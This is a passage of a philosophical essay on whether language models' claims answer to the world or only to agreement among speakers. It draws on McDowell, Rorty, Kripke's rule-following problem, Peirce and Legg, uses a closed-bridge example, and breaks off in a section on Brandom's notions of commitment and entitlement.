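# Whether learned models' claims can answer to the world or only to a community of speakers

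## What it is for a claim to answer to the world

Unlike most objects, beliefs, sentences, maps and photographs are about things. Philosophers call this property intentionality, or aboutness. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, trace the term to the Scholastics of the Middle Ages, who took it from a Latin verb for pointing or aiming, and then to the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano, who held that all mental phenomena have it and no physical phenomena do. Something that is about the world can be wrong about it. A sailor who believes that an iceberg lies ahead, for example, is mistaken if the sea is clear. Large language models, which are programs that learn from huge collections of text, produce sentences that read as statements of fact. Philosophers disagree about whether those sentences are right or wrong in the way a person's statements are, and by what standard.

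Suppose a driver asks a language model about the bridge she takes to work, and the model outputs "The bridge is open". The model's training text mentions traffic crossing that bridge hundreds of times, and most people in the town would give her the same answer. But this morning engineers found a crack in a girder and closed the bridge.

A claim is answerable to speakers when its correctness depends on what a community accepts or lets pass, and to the world when its correctness depends on the state of its subject matter, whatever anyone accepts. The sentence about the bridge is correct by the first standard, since nearly every competent speaker in town would let it pass. It is wrong by the second, because it has truth conditions, meaning a way things must be for it to be true, and the bridge does not meet them this afternoon. By evening the news will have spread and speakers will reject the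 sentence too, so the two standards will agree again. They agree most of the time, which is why the difference is easy to overlook. The difference is hard to find at all for some claims. Whether "colour" is an acceptable spelling in Britain, for example, depends on what British writers accept, so the speakers are the subject matter.

The present use of "answerable" in philosophy comes largely from John McDowell's *Mind and World* (1994). Rorty (1998) quotes the passage that explains it in *The Very Idea of Human Answerability to the World*. McDowell writes that to see a belief or judgement as directed at the world, we have to put it in a "normative context", where things can be right or wrong and do not merely happen. A judgement that things are a certain way is a stance that a person takes correctly or incorrectly, depending on whether things are that way. Both true and false judgements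 therefore answer to the world. Rorty disputes much of McDowell's picture, but he grants that the phrase is plausible for a perceptual judgement such as "This is red". He finds it less applicable to "We ought to love one another" or to claims about transfinite numbers. The sentence about the bridge is close to a perceptual judgement, so it is a favourable case for McDowell.

Answering to the world is different from being reliable or well informed. A neighbour who crossed the bridge last night has good grounds for telling the driver that it is open, but he is wrong. In a 1999 lecture published in Willaschek's *Reason and Nature* (2000), McDowell argues that the question whether some of our thinking amounts to knowledge cannot arise unless our thinking already has content that reality can make correct or incorrect. So if a model's outputs matched the facts 99 times in 100, that score alone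 would not show that they answer to the facts. Nor would a poor score show that they do not, because outputs can fall short of a standard only if the standard applies to them.

### Correctness and mere dependence

A thermometer illustrates the normative part of the definition. Suppose one hangs on a wall in air at 22 degrees, and sunlight then warms the bulb until the mercury reads 30. The mercury is behaving normally, because the bulb is at 30 degrees. People call the reading wrong because they hung the thermometer there to measure the temperature of the air. Heat moves the mercury in the same way before and after the sun reaches the bulb, so the causal relation alone cannot make one reading right and the other wrong.

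If a thermometer's reading simply meant whatever regularly causes it, a reading of 30 would mean "air at 30 degrees, or cooler air with sun on the bulb", and the thermometer would never be wrong. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, treat this as the standard difficulty for theories that explain content by causes alone. On their account, a representation differs from a mere effect because it can be wrong, so a theory of content has to explain what would make a state incorrect as well as what causes it.

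McDowell describes the same gap as a difference between two ways of understanding something. A physicist explains the rising mercury by a law. Someone who asks why the neighbour believes the bridge is open may want to know his reasons and whether they are good ones. McDowell calls the setting in which that kind of question makes sense the "space of reasons", a term he takes from Wilfrid Sellars, a mid-twentieth-century American philosopher.

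The model's sentence has the kind of causal explanation a physicist would give. The training text shaped the numbers stored in the model, and those numbers, together with the driver's question, produced the word "open". This explanation would be exactly the same if the engineers had found no crack, so it explains why the sentence appeared on the screen but doesn't settle whether the sentence is a mistake.

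### Three questions about one sentence

Arguments about sentences like this one often conflate three questions. Can somebody interpret the sentence as true or false? Does it have that content without an interpreter supplying it? And does the standard of correctness apply to whatever produced the sentence, so that a false sentence is the producer's own error?

It takes little for a text to be open to interpretation. The driver reads English, she takes the words to be about a particular bridge, and on that reading they are false. Critics who hold that a model's outputs have no meaning of their own can accept all of this. According to Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?*, these critics claim that any apparent meaning comes entirely from what users project onto the text.

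Whether a system's content must come from its users is an older dispute. Dennett and Haugeland set out the common view that ink marks about Napoleon are about him only because people who know of him use them to communicate. On this view, the marks have derived intentionality, while the thoughts of the people who use them have original intentionality. Their example is an encyclopedia loaded into a computer and turned into a question-answering system. On the common view, the system is still a tool and its answers are about things only through our use of it, even though naive users might think they were in touch with another mind.

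Their other example is a soft-drink machine that accepts American quarters. It also accepts Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984, because they were struck on American coin stock and a standard machine cannot tell the two apart. In Ohio, accepting a balboa is a mistake. If the machine is moved to Panama, accepting a quarter becomes the mistake, because the owners there want balboas, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

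Dennett and Haugeland do not endorse the usual conclusion from such cases, that no artefact could ever have original intentionality. They call it a persuasive theme but not really an argument. They think the most promising approach denies that the aboutness of mental representations is original in any special sense. So asking whether a model's content is original or derived already uses a distinction that some philosophers reject.

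Whether the standard binds the producer is a question about responsibility. Brandom (2014) traces this idea to Immanuel Kant, who held that judgements differ from what merely natural creatures do because we are responsible for our judgements. To judge is to commit oneself, and the concepts one applies determine what one is committed to. The philosopher Josefa Toribio uses this idea to distinguish mindless misrepresentation from cognitive error. In mindless misrepresentation, a system represents something wrongly without malfunctioning, but we cannot hold it responsible for the mistake. A mistake is a cognitive error if we can hold the system responsible for it. If mindless misrepresentation exists, a state can be wrong about the world even though nobody is answerable for the error.

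Much of the apparent disagreement among recent writers about whether language models "take part in language" comes from their different conditions for taking part. Leighton distinguishes responsiveness to norms, which includes adjusting an answer after a correction, from ownership of norms, which means treating one's claims as commitments that others may hold one to. On Leighton's account, language models have only responsiveness, but that is enough to make them participants in linguistic practice. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) sets a stricter condition, requiring experience, intentionality and accountability, and treats a system without them as only something that people use within their own practices. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) distinguishes contributing to the circulation of messages from taking part in the exchange of reasons.

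A parrot, a printed timetable and a human witness show how the answers can differ.

A parrot in a café beside a bridge has picked up the sentence "The bridge is open" from the customers. A visitor can interpret the sound as a statement, and today the statement would be false. But the parrot has no view about the bridge, and the sentence gets its meaning from the people who use it. No one would accuse the bird of misleading the visitor. The same parrot may also panic at a hawk-shaped kite. Many philosophers would say that it then misrepresents the kite as a predator, whether or not anyone interprets it that way. If they are right, the panic has content that doesn't come from anyone else, even though it makes no sense to hold the parrot responsible for it or demand that the parrot justify it or take it back.

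The timetable at the bus stop lists an 8:15 service over the bridge. Its content is much more determinate than that of the parrot's squawk. A passenger who reads "8:15" as a price has misread it, because the bus company and the general practice of printing timetables fix what the figures mean. Leighton gives inscriptions and maps as examples of things that have determinate content without intentions or consciousness, because people draw inferences from them, check them for correctness and plan by them. That content does not depend on any one reader, though on the common view it does depend on there being people who make and use timetables. The phrase "without an interpreter" obscures the difference between not needing a particular reader and not needing people at all, and much of the argument about language models depends on that difference. Today the 8:15 entry is wrong, and passengers will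 complain to the company, which is responsible to them for the error in a way the sheet of paper is not.

The witness lives next to the bridge and tells a police officer on the telephone, "The bridge is open." The officer can interpret her words, but on most accounts what she means by them does not depend on his interpretation. If he mishears "bridge" as "fridge", she has still spoken about the bridge. The standard also binds her, so he can ask how she knows. If she last looked out of the window yesterday, she ought to say so, and once she learns that the bridge is closed, she has a claim to withdraw.

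All three are wrong about the bridge in some sense, but only the witness has made a mistake she has to answer for. An argument that starts from one of the questions can therefore end up answering a different one by mistake. Leighton identifies one case. The philosopher Paul Grice analysed a speaker's meaning in terms of an intention to produce a belief in the hearer partly through the hearer's recognition of that intention. Critics point out that language models have no such intentions. Leighton observes that it is easy to move from there to saying that models have no intentions at all, and then that their outputs are not about anything. That conclusion doesn't follow from the lack of Gricean intentions, since the timetable has none either and is still about buses.

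### What training rewards

A language model's behaviour comes from training, so training's standards of success are relevant to all three questions. The model is a neural network, a large set of simple computing units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. Training adjusts the weights in very many small steps so that the network does better on some measure.

Pretraining scores the network on how well it predicts the next token of text, which may be a whole word or part of one. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next in the document, so a confident wrong guess receives a large penalty. Suppose that passages like the driver's question continue with "open" 95 times in 100 and with "closed" 5 times. If the network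 gives "open" the probability *p* and "closed" the rest, its average penalty is −0.95 ln *p* − 0.05 ln(1 − *p*), which is lowest, at about 0.20, when *p* is 0.95. A network that gave 0.95 to "closed", the true answer this afternoon, would have an average penalty of about 2.85 on the same text.

Pretraining thus compares each prediction with the text, never with the bridge the text describes. It is still connected to the facts, because people who had looked at bridges wrote much of the text. After the words "engineers shut the road at dawn", for example, the more likely continuation is "closed".

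Pretraining produces what Millière and Buckner call a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it further on sample conversations, judging its output by how well it matches examples that somebody wrote or selected. Training on human feedback usually comes next. People rank several answers to the same request, and the developers adjust the weights to make the preferred kind of answer more probable. Often they first train a second model to predict the rankings and use its scores in place of new human judgements. The standard here comes from the raters and their instructions, which typically ask for helpful, honest and harmless answers. A rater who has heard about the crack will mark down "The bridge is open", but one who hasn't may well prefer it to a true answer that sounds odd.

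Training on checkable rewards replaces the rater with a test. The model produces many attempts at a programming task, a computer runs each attempt, and the developers reinforce the ones that give the right results. For a mathematical proof, a program can check every step. People choose the test, and may choose badly, but after that nobody's opinion decides whether an attempt passes. A question about a bridge has no such test unless someone supplies one, such as a sensor on the barrier. The training would then reward agreement with the sensor, and if the sensor had jammed in the "up" position, the answer "open" would earn the reward whether or not it was true.

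None of these standards alone settles what the finished model's outputs answer to. Millière and Buckner warn against the redescription fallacy, the inference that because pretraining minimises prediction error, predicting tokens is all a model does. This inference leaves out the later stages of training and treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of it. Similarly, the witness learned the word "open" from adults who approved when she used it as they did, but few would conclude that her statement to the police is correct whenever those adults would approve of it. Whether training can give a model's internal states the function of tracking the world is a separate dispute.

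A model may now have more than text to go on. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) already described OpenAI's GPT-4V, which took images as well as text, and many current systems also search the web and operate other software. A model is limited to text when it answers from its weights and the driver's question alone. In that case, the bridge can affect the model's answer of "open" only through what people wrote before the training data was collected, and no one could then have written about this morning's closure. A system with a search tool might find the road authority's notice, and one with access to a traffic camera might receive a picture of the lowered barrier. Either could output "The bridge is closed" a few minutes after the engineers had shut it.

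## Whether agreement among speakers can be the only standard

A person who does sums alone, with nobody to correct her, can be sure of every answer, but it is harder to say what would make any of them wrong. Ludwig Wittgenstein raised this problem in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), and Saul Kripke gave it its best-known form in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Many philosophers have concluded from it that correctness needs a community, and some go further, holding that correctness is nothing more than the community's agreement.

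### Plus and quus

Suppose a woman has done many additions, but never with a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57 and she answers 125. A sceptic replies that, given what she has always meant by "plus", the right answer is 5. Perhaps she has always meant a different function, which Kripke calls quus. The quus of two numbers is their ordinary sum if both are below 57, and 5 otherwise. Every sum she has done fits quus as well as it fits plus. The sceptic asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant plus. He grants that 68 and 57 make 125, and he doesn't doubt her memory.

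She may say she learned a general method, not a list of answers. To add two numbers, she counts out two heaps of marbles, pushes them together and counts the result. But she has also used the word "count" only finitely many times. Perhaps by "count" she meant "quount", where to quount a heap is to count it in the ordinary way unless it was made by combining two heaps, at least one of which had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. Any further rule she cites to explain the last one can be reinterpreted in the same way.

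A better reply appeals to her dispositions. If anyone had asked her last year, she would have said 125, so she meant plus. Kripke objects that her dispositions are finite, because some numbers are too long for her to take in before she dies, whereas addition gives an answer for all of them. He also objects that she is disposed to make mistakes. If she tends to forget to carry, she will answer 115. If she means whatever function matches her dispositions, then she means one on which 115 is correct, and she has made no mistake. He adds that even a complete account of what she would say leaves out what she ought to say. On the dispositional theory, whatever seems right to her is right, and Wittgenstein said that in such a case we can no longer talk about "right" at all.

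Suppose engineers train a small neural network on every ordered pair of whole numbers from 0 to 56, which is 3,249 sums, until all its answers are correct. Plus and quus agree on all of these pairs, so a network that computed quus would get the same perfect score as one that computed plus. The engineers then enter 68 and 57, and the network outputs 115.

The network's weights fix an output for every pair of numbers it can take in, and some function matches those outputs exactly. The answer 115 is correct for that function, even though the obvious description is that the network is adding and has dropped a carry. The engineers can list far more of the network's dispositions than anyone could list of the woman's, but they still can't tell from the list which outputs are errors. They might find a part of the network that usually carries the one. That would help to explain the output, but they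 would still have to decide whether the network is an adder that has failed or something else working normally. Kripke made a similar point about calculating machines, whose gears can slip or melt. People say that such a machine has broken down because they know what its designer wanted it to do. The network's designers are the engineers, so the question becomes what they meant by "plus", and their past use of the word is as finite as the woman's.

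### The communal answer and its cost

On Wittgenstein's behalf, Kripke gives up the search for a fact about the individual and instead describes when people are entitled to say that someone means addition. A teacher says it of a child whose answers agree with hers often enough. A shopper relies on the grocer to add as he does. If someone keeps answering 5 where everyone else answers 125, the others stop treating her as someone who means addition. Alone, she has only her own inclinations to go by, but among other people she can be sure of an answer and still disagree with everyone else, which restores the difference between what seems right to her and what is right.

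Kripke refused to say that the right answer is simply the one the community agrees on, because that would be the dispositional theory again, applied to a community instead of an individual. Crispin Wright came much closer to saying it in *Wittgenstein on the Foundations of Mathematics* (1980). On the view he set out there, an individual can fail to meet the community's standard, but the community itself has no standard to meet because there is no authority above it.

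The problem with making agreement the only standard is that a whole community could never be wrong. If everyone started dropping carries on Tuesday, 115 would be the right answer on Tuesday. Or suppose a girder in a bridge cracks on Sunday night, everyone in town agrees on Monday that the bridge is safe, and engineers find the crack on Tuesday. If agreement is the standard, the sentence "The bridge is safe" was correct on Monday, and the engineers changed what was correct when they reported the crack. The engineers would say instead that the bridge had been unsafe since Sunday and that everyone, including them, had been mistaken.

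A defender might judge Monday's sentence by what the town accepts on Tuesday. This gives the right result if somebody finds the crack, but not if a flood carries the bridge away on Monday night and nobody ever learns of the crack. Appealing to a community also doesn't fully answer Kripke's sceptic, because even all the additions people have ever done are finite in number, and they fit some function like quus with a larger number in place of 57.

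McDowell rejected both the paradox and the communal answer in a 1984 paper, *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule*. He argued that the paradox arises only if understanding a rule always means interpreting it, since each interpretation then needs another. Someone brought up in the custom of adding understands "68 + 57" without first having to interpret it. She could not have learned to do so without other people, but it doesn't follow that the right answer depends on what those people accept. Kripke's problem supports a claim about what it takes to become a speaker, but the claim that speakers' agreement is the only standard needs a separate argument, which Rorty offers.

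### Rorty's case for solidarity

In *Solidarity or Objectivity?* (1985), Rorty contrasts two ways people try to make sense of their lives. They can tell a story about what they contribute to a community, or they can describe themselves as standing in a direct relation to a nonhuman reality. He recommends the first, which he calls solidarity, and thinks it can serve every useful purpose of the second. He argues that the desire for objectivity is a desire for as much agreement as possible, reached freely and with as many people as possible.

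Part of Rorty's motive is political. Voparil (2026) connects it with Rorty's opposition to authority in general, and with his view that other human beings are "our only source of guidance" in both ethics and the theory of knowledge. Rorty thought that people who defer to Reality are repeating an older deference to God, and that a mature culture could do without both.

Critics usually call this relativism, and Rorty usually denied it. According to duckrabbit's *Rorty and his critics* (2007), an essay on a philosophy blog, Rorty holds that people cannot believe whatever they like, because their community's norms constrain them. Norms differ between cultures, and nobody can step outside all of them to choose a set, so each of us has to start with our own. We can revise those norms in a conversation that has no fixed end. On this view, the townspeople who called the bridge safe would have been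 wrong to ignore the engineers' report, because people in their community listen to engineers.

Rorty's main argument begins with the claim that people always justify a belief to some audience, such as a court, a town council or the readers of an engineering journal, and that what satisfies one audience may not satisfy another. Someone who wonders whether her justified belief is also true can only look for more reasons for and against it. She cannot bypass those reasons and compare the belief directly with the facts. Gascoigne and Bacon, in *Taking Rorty Seriously*, quote Rorty's conclusion that assessing truth and assessing justification are, "when the question is about what I should believe now, the same activity". In a 1995 essay, Rorty added that truth cannot be a goal of inquiry, because people must be able to recognise a goal when they reach it, or at least know that they are approaching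 it.

Rorty distinguished three uses of the word "true". In the endorsing use, calling a sentence true means agreeing with it or recommending it. In the cautionary use, someone says that a belief is fully justified but perhaps not true, as a reminder that a better-informed audience may one day reject it. The disquotational use lets people move between talking about a sentence and using it, because "'Snow is white' is true" means no more than "Snow is white". Rorty thought that none of these uses requires sentences to fit or picture the world.

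The cautionary use of "true" fits Rorty's account less easily than the other uses do. On Monday, a careful resident might say, "We all have good reason to think that the bridge is safe, but it may not be true." Rorty would take this as a warning that a better-informed audience might disagree, but she is more likely to be worried about the bridge. If everyone who could inspect the girder were going to drown that night, no better-informed audience would ever exist. She would have no less reason to stay off the bridge if she learned this.

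Rorty's complaint about McDowell's examples is stronger. He finds "answerable to the world" plausible for "This is red" but much less so for moral and mathematical claims, or for the literary judgement that Proust was only an effete petit bourgeois. He says that critics of the correspondence theory, which holds that a statement is true when it matches some part of reality, have always objected to taking perceptual judgements as a model for all others. If redness is the model, then someone who says that people ought to love one another seems to need a moral object for her sentence to match. Since nobody can find one, the sentence looks defective beside "This is red". Rorty would rather drop the model than demote ethics. Gascoigne and Bacon report that Cheryl Misak, who disagrees with Rorty about a great deal, also rejects the correspondence theory because it would rule out truth in politics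 and morality.

### McDowell on cold fusion

McDowell replied in *Towards Rehabilitating Objectivity*, published in Brandom's edited volume *Rorty and His Critics* (2000). He agrees with Rorty that nobody can compare beliefs with a bare reality from outside all human practice, and that the traditional search for a guarantee that thought reaches the world was misguided. But he thinks Rorty rejects a harmless way of talking along with a bad theory.

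His example is the claim that nobody has yet achieved cold fusion in the laboratory. In March 1989 two chemists in Utah, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature in a cell of heavy water, and that the cell gave off more heat than chemical reactions could produce. Other laboratories tried to repeat the result and mostly failed. Physicists now generally accept that the claim was mistaken.

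McDowell asks what it is for someone to be justified in saying that cold fusion has not been achieved. Rorty would ask "to whom?", and the answer would be an audience, such as today's physicists. McDowell thinks "in the light of what?" is the more relevant question. The answer to that is that the cells stayed cool and the detectors found too few neutrons, and it need not mention anyone's willingness to be convinced. A speaker may persuade an audience without a good answer to the second question, as a skilled publicist might have done in the spring of 1989, or may have a good answer and persuade nobody.

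The next step uses disquotation, which Rorty already accepts. The sentence "Cold fusion has not been achieved" is true if, and only if, cold fusion has not been achieved. That condition concerns deuterium and laboratories, not speakers, audiences or approval. McDowell then observes that people who make claims treat this condition as a norm, so it is correct to claim that cold fusion has not been achieved only if it has not been achieved. Anyone who understands the sentence knows this without a theory of how words relate to things.

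This norm can conflict with the norm of saying what one's peers will accept. If every physicist had believed Fleischmann and Pons, it would have been acceptable among physicists to say that cold fusion had been achieved, but the claim would still have been incorrect. McDowell argues that Rorty cannot keep the norm of peer acceptance and discard the norm of answering to the world. If people only had to agree with one another, nothing they said would be a claim about fusion or anything else. Their speech would be like a crowd's chant, which need not be about anything, and a speaker could go wrong only by falling out of step with the others.

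McDowell's argument also weakens the complaint about ethics and mathematics. Disquotation works as well for "There are many transfinite numbers" as it does for "This is red". It is correct to claim that there are many transfinite numbers only if there are many, and this doesn't require numbers to affect the mind as a red surface affects the eye. The norm applies this widely because it leaves open what the existence of many transfinite numbers consists in, and whether that has something to do with mathematicians. It also applies to claims about the spelling of "colour", whose truth depends on the habits of British writers. The norm therefore gives Rorty no reason to accept that ethics has a subject matter independent of human agreement.

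### What Rorty conceded

Rorty was not persuaded by McDowell, but Bjørn Ramberg, another contributor to the same volume, did change his mind. Donald Davidson, the American philosopher on whose work both sides drew, had argued that concepts such as belief and meaning cannot be reduced to those of natural science. McDowell reports in *The Constitutive Ideal of Rationality* that Rorty deplored the suggestion that there was anything special about this irreducibility. According to Rydenfelt (2026), Ramberg defended Davidson by arguing that we need the vocabulary of belief and meaning to understand ourselves as agents at all, and Rorty considerably revised his own views on truth in his reply.

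duckrabbit quotes the reply. Rorty says that Ramberg has persuaded him to abandon two doctrines that he had been "preaching for years". One was that the notion of getting things right has to go. The other was that "true of" and "refers to" do not name relations between words and the world. He now thinks that he was wrong to move from criticising one theory of truth, on which true sentences accurately represent the intrinsic nature of reality, to denying that true statements get things right.

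He then lists the views he has not given up, including his rejection of McDowell's norm. "There is no second norm given us by the facts", he writes, beyond the norms that our peers give us. He also still denies that the search for truth differs from the search for happiness.

Rorty again relies on the argument about justification. A physicist who tries to say only what she can justify to competent colleagues will run the experiment, check the detectors and answer objections. She will do exactly the same things if she tries to say only what is so, and a pragmatist holds that a difference with no effect on practice is not worth arguing about.

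But a standard can apply to an act even if it supplies no separate method of meeting it. Jurors can judge whether the defendant did it only from the evidence in court, so the instructions "Convict only on sufficient evidence" and "Convict only the guilty" lead them to do the same things. Yet a jury that follows every rule may still convict an innocent man, and people call this a wrongful conviction even if they think the jurors did nothing wrong. Rorty might say that people who call it "wrongful" mean that a later appeal court would quash the verdict. But the appeal court would quash it because the man didn't do it, and he would have been innocent even if no court had ever heard the appeal.

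In an essay that duckrabbit quotes from the same volume, Davidson calls truth objective if a sentence's truth doesn't depend on whether our evidence justifies it, whether our neighbours believe it or whether it is useful. He accepts that truth is objective in this sense, but agrees with Rorty that it is pointless as a goal, because nothing visible distinguishes true beliefs from false ones. On this view, a claim's correctness depends on its subject matter, even though we can aim at correctness only by collecting evidence. This dependence on subject matter is enough for a claim to answer to the world, as the previous section defined it.

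Akeel Bilgrami, another contributor, doubts even the part that Davidson and Rorty agree on. As duckrabbit paraphrases him, an outside observer can say that inquirers never know which of their beliefs are true, but no inquirer can sincerely say this of herself while she keeps those beliefs. To believe that the bridge is safe is already to take "The bridge is safe" to be true. If she cannot tell whether it is true, she doubts it rather than believes it. This challenges Rorty's claim that inquiry can do without truth and still keep belief and justification.

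McDowell's accusation about vocalising in step is less damaging than it looks, because members of the community Rorty describes give reasons and ask for them. When a physicist reports excess heat, her peers expect her to have measured it, and they would not accept agreement among chemists as a substitute. Rorty can therefore say that our peers require us to look at the world. This is a good reply, but a community with such norms does not treat its agreement as final, because its members accept that a measurement may show them all to be wrong. Brandom tries to show how a social practice could produce a standard by which all its members might be wrong, without anyone assuming that standard at the outset.

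After Rorty's concession to Ramberg, he and McDowell disagree about less than their language suggests. Rorty grants that true statements get things right, and he never held that physicists could make cold fusion work by agreeing that it does. But he refuses to call the facts a source of norms, because to him that sounds like an authority issuing orders. duckrabbit thinks McDowell doesn't need to disagree with this refusal in the sense in which it is justified. McDowell's argument shows that agreement among speakers is not the only standard by which a claim can be correct. It doesn't show that inquirers can consult any other standard directly, and Rorty seems to be right that they can't.

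### Truth as the opinion that inquiry would settle on

Charles Sanders Peirce, who founded pragmatism in the 1870s, tied truth to agreement reached by investigating the world. In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), he described the truth as the opinion on which everyone who investigates is fated to agree in the end. In *The Fixation of Belief*, published a year earlier, he had considered a state that settles its citizens' opinions by teaching one doctrine and punishing dissent, which may keep them unanimous for centuries. He contrasted this with science, which lets something outside human thinking determine what people come to believe. If a mayor silences a town's engineers and everyone there agrees forever that a bridge is safe, their agreement doesn't make the claim true in Peirce's sense.

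Bertrand Russell objected that if truth is what people believe at the end of inquiry, then whatever the last people on Earth believe will be true. Misak's reformulation avoids this. As Gascoigne and Bacon explain, she holds that a true belief is one that no further experience or argument would overturn, even if people inquired into the matter as far as they fruitfully could. The last survivors' beliefs may fail this test, because further inquiry might have overturned them had anyone been left to carry it out. Misak says that this conception gives inquirers a reason to seek new evidence and take other people's experience seriously, and that Rorty cannot supply such a reason.

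Gascoigne and Bacon defend Rorty against Misak. They point out that he also wanted us to listen to as wide a circle of people as possible, and that his cautionary use of "true" already allows for a justified belief that turns out to be false. Misak holds that anyone who asserts something is betting that it will stand up to all future evidence. Gascoigne and Bacon answer that nobody has grounds for such a bet, since nobody knows what evidence will turn up. They conclude that Misak has found no difference in behaviour between her inquirers and Rorty's.

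They may be right about how inquirers behave, but Misak and Rorty still disagree about what makes a belief correct. On Misak's view, experience can overturn a belief that satisfies every existing audience. The cells in other laboratories failed to heat up before most physicists had made up their minds, and that failure changed the physicists' opinion. An account that mentions only a series of audiences leaves out the cause of this change.

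Misak's view has difficulty with facts that have left no trace. Suppose exactly 412 people crossed a bridge on a certain day in 1931 and nobody counted them. No amount of inquiry would now overturn either the belief that 412 people crossed or the belief that 413 did, but the two cannot both be true. McDowell's account avoids this problem because "412 people crossed" is true if and only if 412 people crossed. Misak can reply that she is describing what people commit themselves to when they call something true, not defining truth, and someone who asserts a number for that day does expect it to fit any record that comes to light. On this reading, her account supplements McDowell's norm.

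### Legg's Peircean account of generative AI

Legg applies these ideas to language models in *Peirce and Generative AI*, partly to criticize a view close to Rorty's. Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel have argued that because ChatGPT produces texts without an author, we should give up the idea of an ultimate source of meaning and accept that people negotiate standards of truth socially. Legg objects that they consider only two options, social negotiation and a truth that transcends all practice. Peirce offers a third, in which truth depends on what people do together but is still the same for everyone.

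Legg's argument rests on Peirce's classification of signs. An icon stands for something by sharing its structure, as a map does. An index is directly connected to its object, like a pointing finger or a yellow sky that indicates a distant bushfire. A symbol stands for its object by a convention or rule, as most words do. Legg imagines a naturalist who finds a bright pink beetle and names it *Lamprima roseata*. The name begins as an index, tied to the insect in front of her. She then attaches descriptions to the name, such as "bright pink" and "mates at dusk", which are icons. When other people find more specimens, they correct the descriptions and fit them into what biologists already know, which turns the name into a general symbol they can use to make predictions. If nobody else had used the name, it would not have become a proper sign.

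According to Legg, language models have captured symbols extremely well but indices and icons hardly at all. They learn in very fine detail which words go together. But they have no indices, and so, she says, no "accountability to" particular objects in the world. She cites OpenAI's 2022 explanation that ChatGPT gives plausible but false answers partly because its reinforcement learning had "no source of truth". She also argues that the models lack the icons that matter for logic. In a 2023 exchange, ChatGPT wrote that Romeo kills himself at the end of the play, then that there was no way of knowing whether he dies in it. On a 2024 test of propositional logic, ChatGPT scored 48 per cent and GPT-4 scored 64 per cent.

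This evidence has become less convincing. The errors in logic come from early models, and later models do much better on such problems, so the errors can't establish what language models in general can't do. OpenAI's remark described training that relied on human raters, whereas training on checkable rewards does provide a kind of source of truth for computer programs and formal proofs. And a model with access to a traffic camera receives what Peirce would have called an index of the barrier.

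Legg also moves too quickly from connection to accountability. The thermometer in the sun is as directly connected to its surroundings as anything could be, but that doesn't make its reading of 30 degrees a mistake. Most people who talk about Napoleon have never had any direct connection with him, yet their claims can still be false. Books and teachers link them to him through other people who did have contact with him. A language model trained on those books may or may not inherit the same link.

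Legg's account can meet part of this objection, because she doesn't think that indices are sufficient either. She discusses the geneticist Craig Venter, who sequenced DNA from seawater and found thousands of apparently new species. He knew only that their sequences matched no others in the database. A journalist had presented this as discovery without theory. Legg replies that Venter had at most introduced some new indices, which would mean nothing unless a community studied the organisms. By the same reasoning, a language model connected to a camera would not be an inquirer unless it also tested and revised beliefs with others. Legg allows that models might one day join communities of inquiry, but concludes that current ones cannot form the right relations with the world and with other inquirers.

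Another study Legg cites suggests what can happen when a community of speakers loses contact with the world. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that training models indiscriminately on text from other models caused irreversible defects in the new models. Legg compares this to a message that becomes garbled as people whisper it along a line. Developers who check generated text before they use it may avoid the problem. The study also concerns what keeps outputs accurate, not what standard they have to meet. Still, the result fits Peirce's view that indices hold our thinking to realities we did not invent.

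### From human claims to a model's outputs

McDowell argues that wherever someone makes a claim, there is a norm that comes from the claim's subject matter. This doesn't settle who or what makes claims. Disquotation doesn't settle it either, since it applies to sentences. "The bridge is open" is true if and only if the bridge is open, whether the words come from a witness, a parrot or a language model.

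We would repeat the redescription fallacy if we concluded that McDowell's phrase about vocalising in step fits a language model just because pretraining rewards the network for continuing a text as people would have continued it.

Rorty's position doesn't make the question any easier, because if the only norms are those our peers give us, a model's outputs are subject to them only if the model counts as a peer or its users count as the speakers. Gascoigne and Bacon explain that Rorty saw many philosophical disputes as questions about how we should choose to talk, which he called cultural politics. He might have treated this one the same way and asked what we would gain or lose by counting language models among those with whom we exchange reasons. McDowell would answer that deciding to treat something as a maker of claims cannot by itself make it one.

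We can put his own question to the model. If the driver asks what its claim that the bridge is open is based on, the output may be that last month's traffic reports showed cars crossing. If the witness gave this answer, she would be giving a reason she had for her first statement, and she would have to reconsider the statement if the reason turned out to be bad. The model's second sentence might be a reason for its first in the same way, or it might only be a likely thing to follow such a question, and the driver couldn't tell which from the two sentences alone.

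## How social practice might produce objective content

Pragmatists explain language by starting from what speakers do with it. Reinikainen writes in *Brandom and the Pragmatist Quest for Semantic Objectivity* that critics have complained since the time of Peirce and William James that this approach has trouble with objectivity. A pragmatist who gives up the correspondence theory still has to show how the world constrains what people say about it. Brandom argues in *Objectivity and the Normative Fine Structure of Rationality* that people who hold one another to what they say make claims that could be wrong even if everyone accepted them.

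A speaker can have the right to make an assertion that is false, as the neighbour did when he told the driver that the bridge was open. Assertibility theories of meaning treat an assertion as a move in a game, like castling in chess, and identify the meaning of a sentence with the conditions under which the rules allow a speaker to assert it. These theories easily explain why the neighbour had the right to say what he did, but it is harder to see how rules that permitted his assertion could also make it incorrect.

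Assertibility theorists have usually replied that a true sentence is one that somebody with ideal evidence could assert. Brandom thinks this is hopeless because he doubts anyone can say which evidence is ideal without relying on the notion of truth. He keeps the comparison with a game, but his players must track two things about each other instead of one.

### What "The bridge is open" commits a speaker to

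The first is commitment, which is what a speaker binds himself to by making a claim. Someone who asserts "The bridge is open" is bound to accept that cars may cross it and that no closure order is in force. If he refuses, he has not done as he ought to, but he has still said that the bridge is open.

The second is entitlement, the right to a commitment. He might have it because he saw cars crossing, or because someone reliable told him. Two claims are incompatible when commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. A man committed to "Engineers have closed the bridge to all traffic" cannot also be entitled to "The bridge is open". He may still be committed to both, as people often are when they haven't connected two pieces of information.

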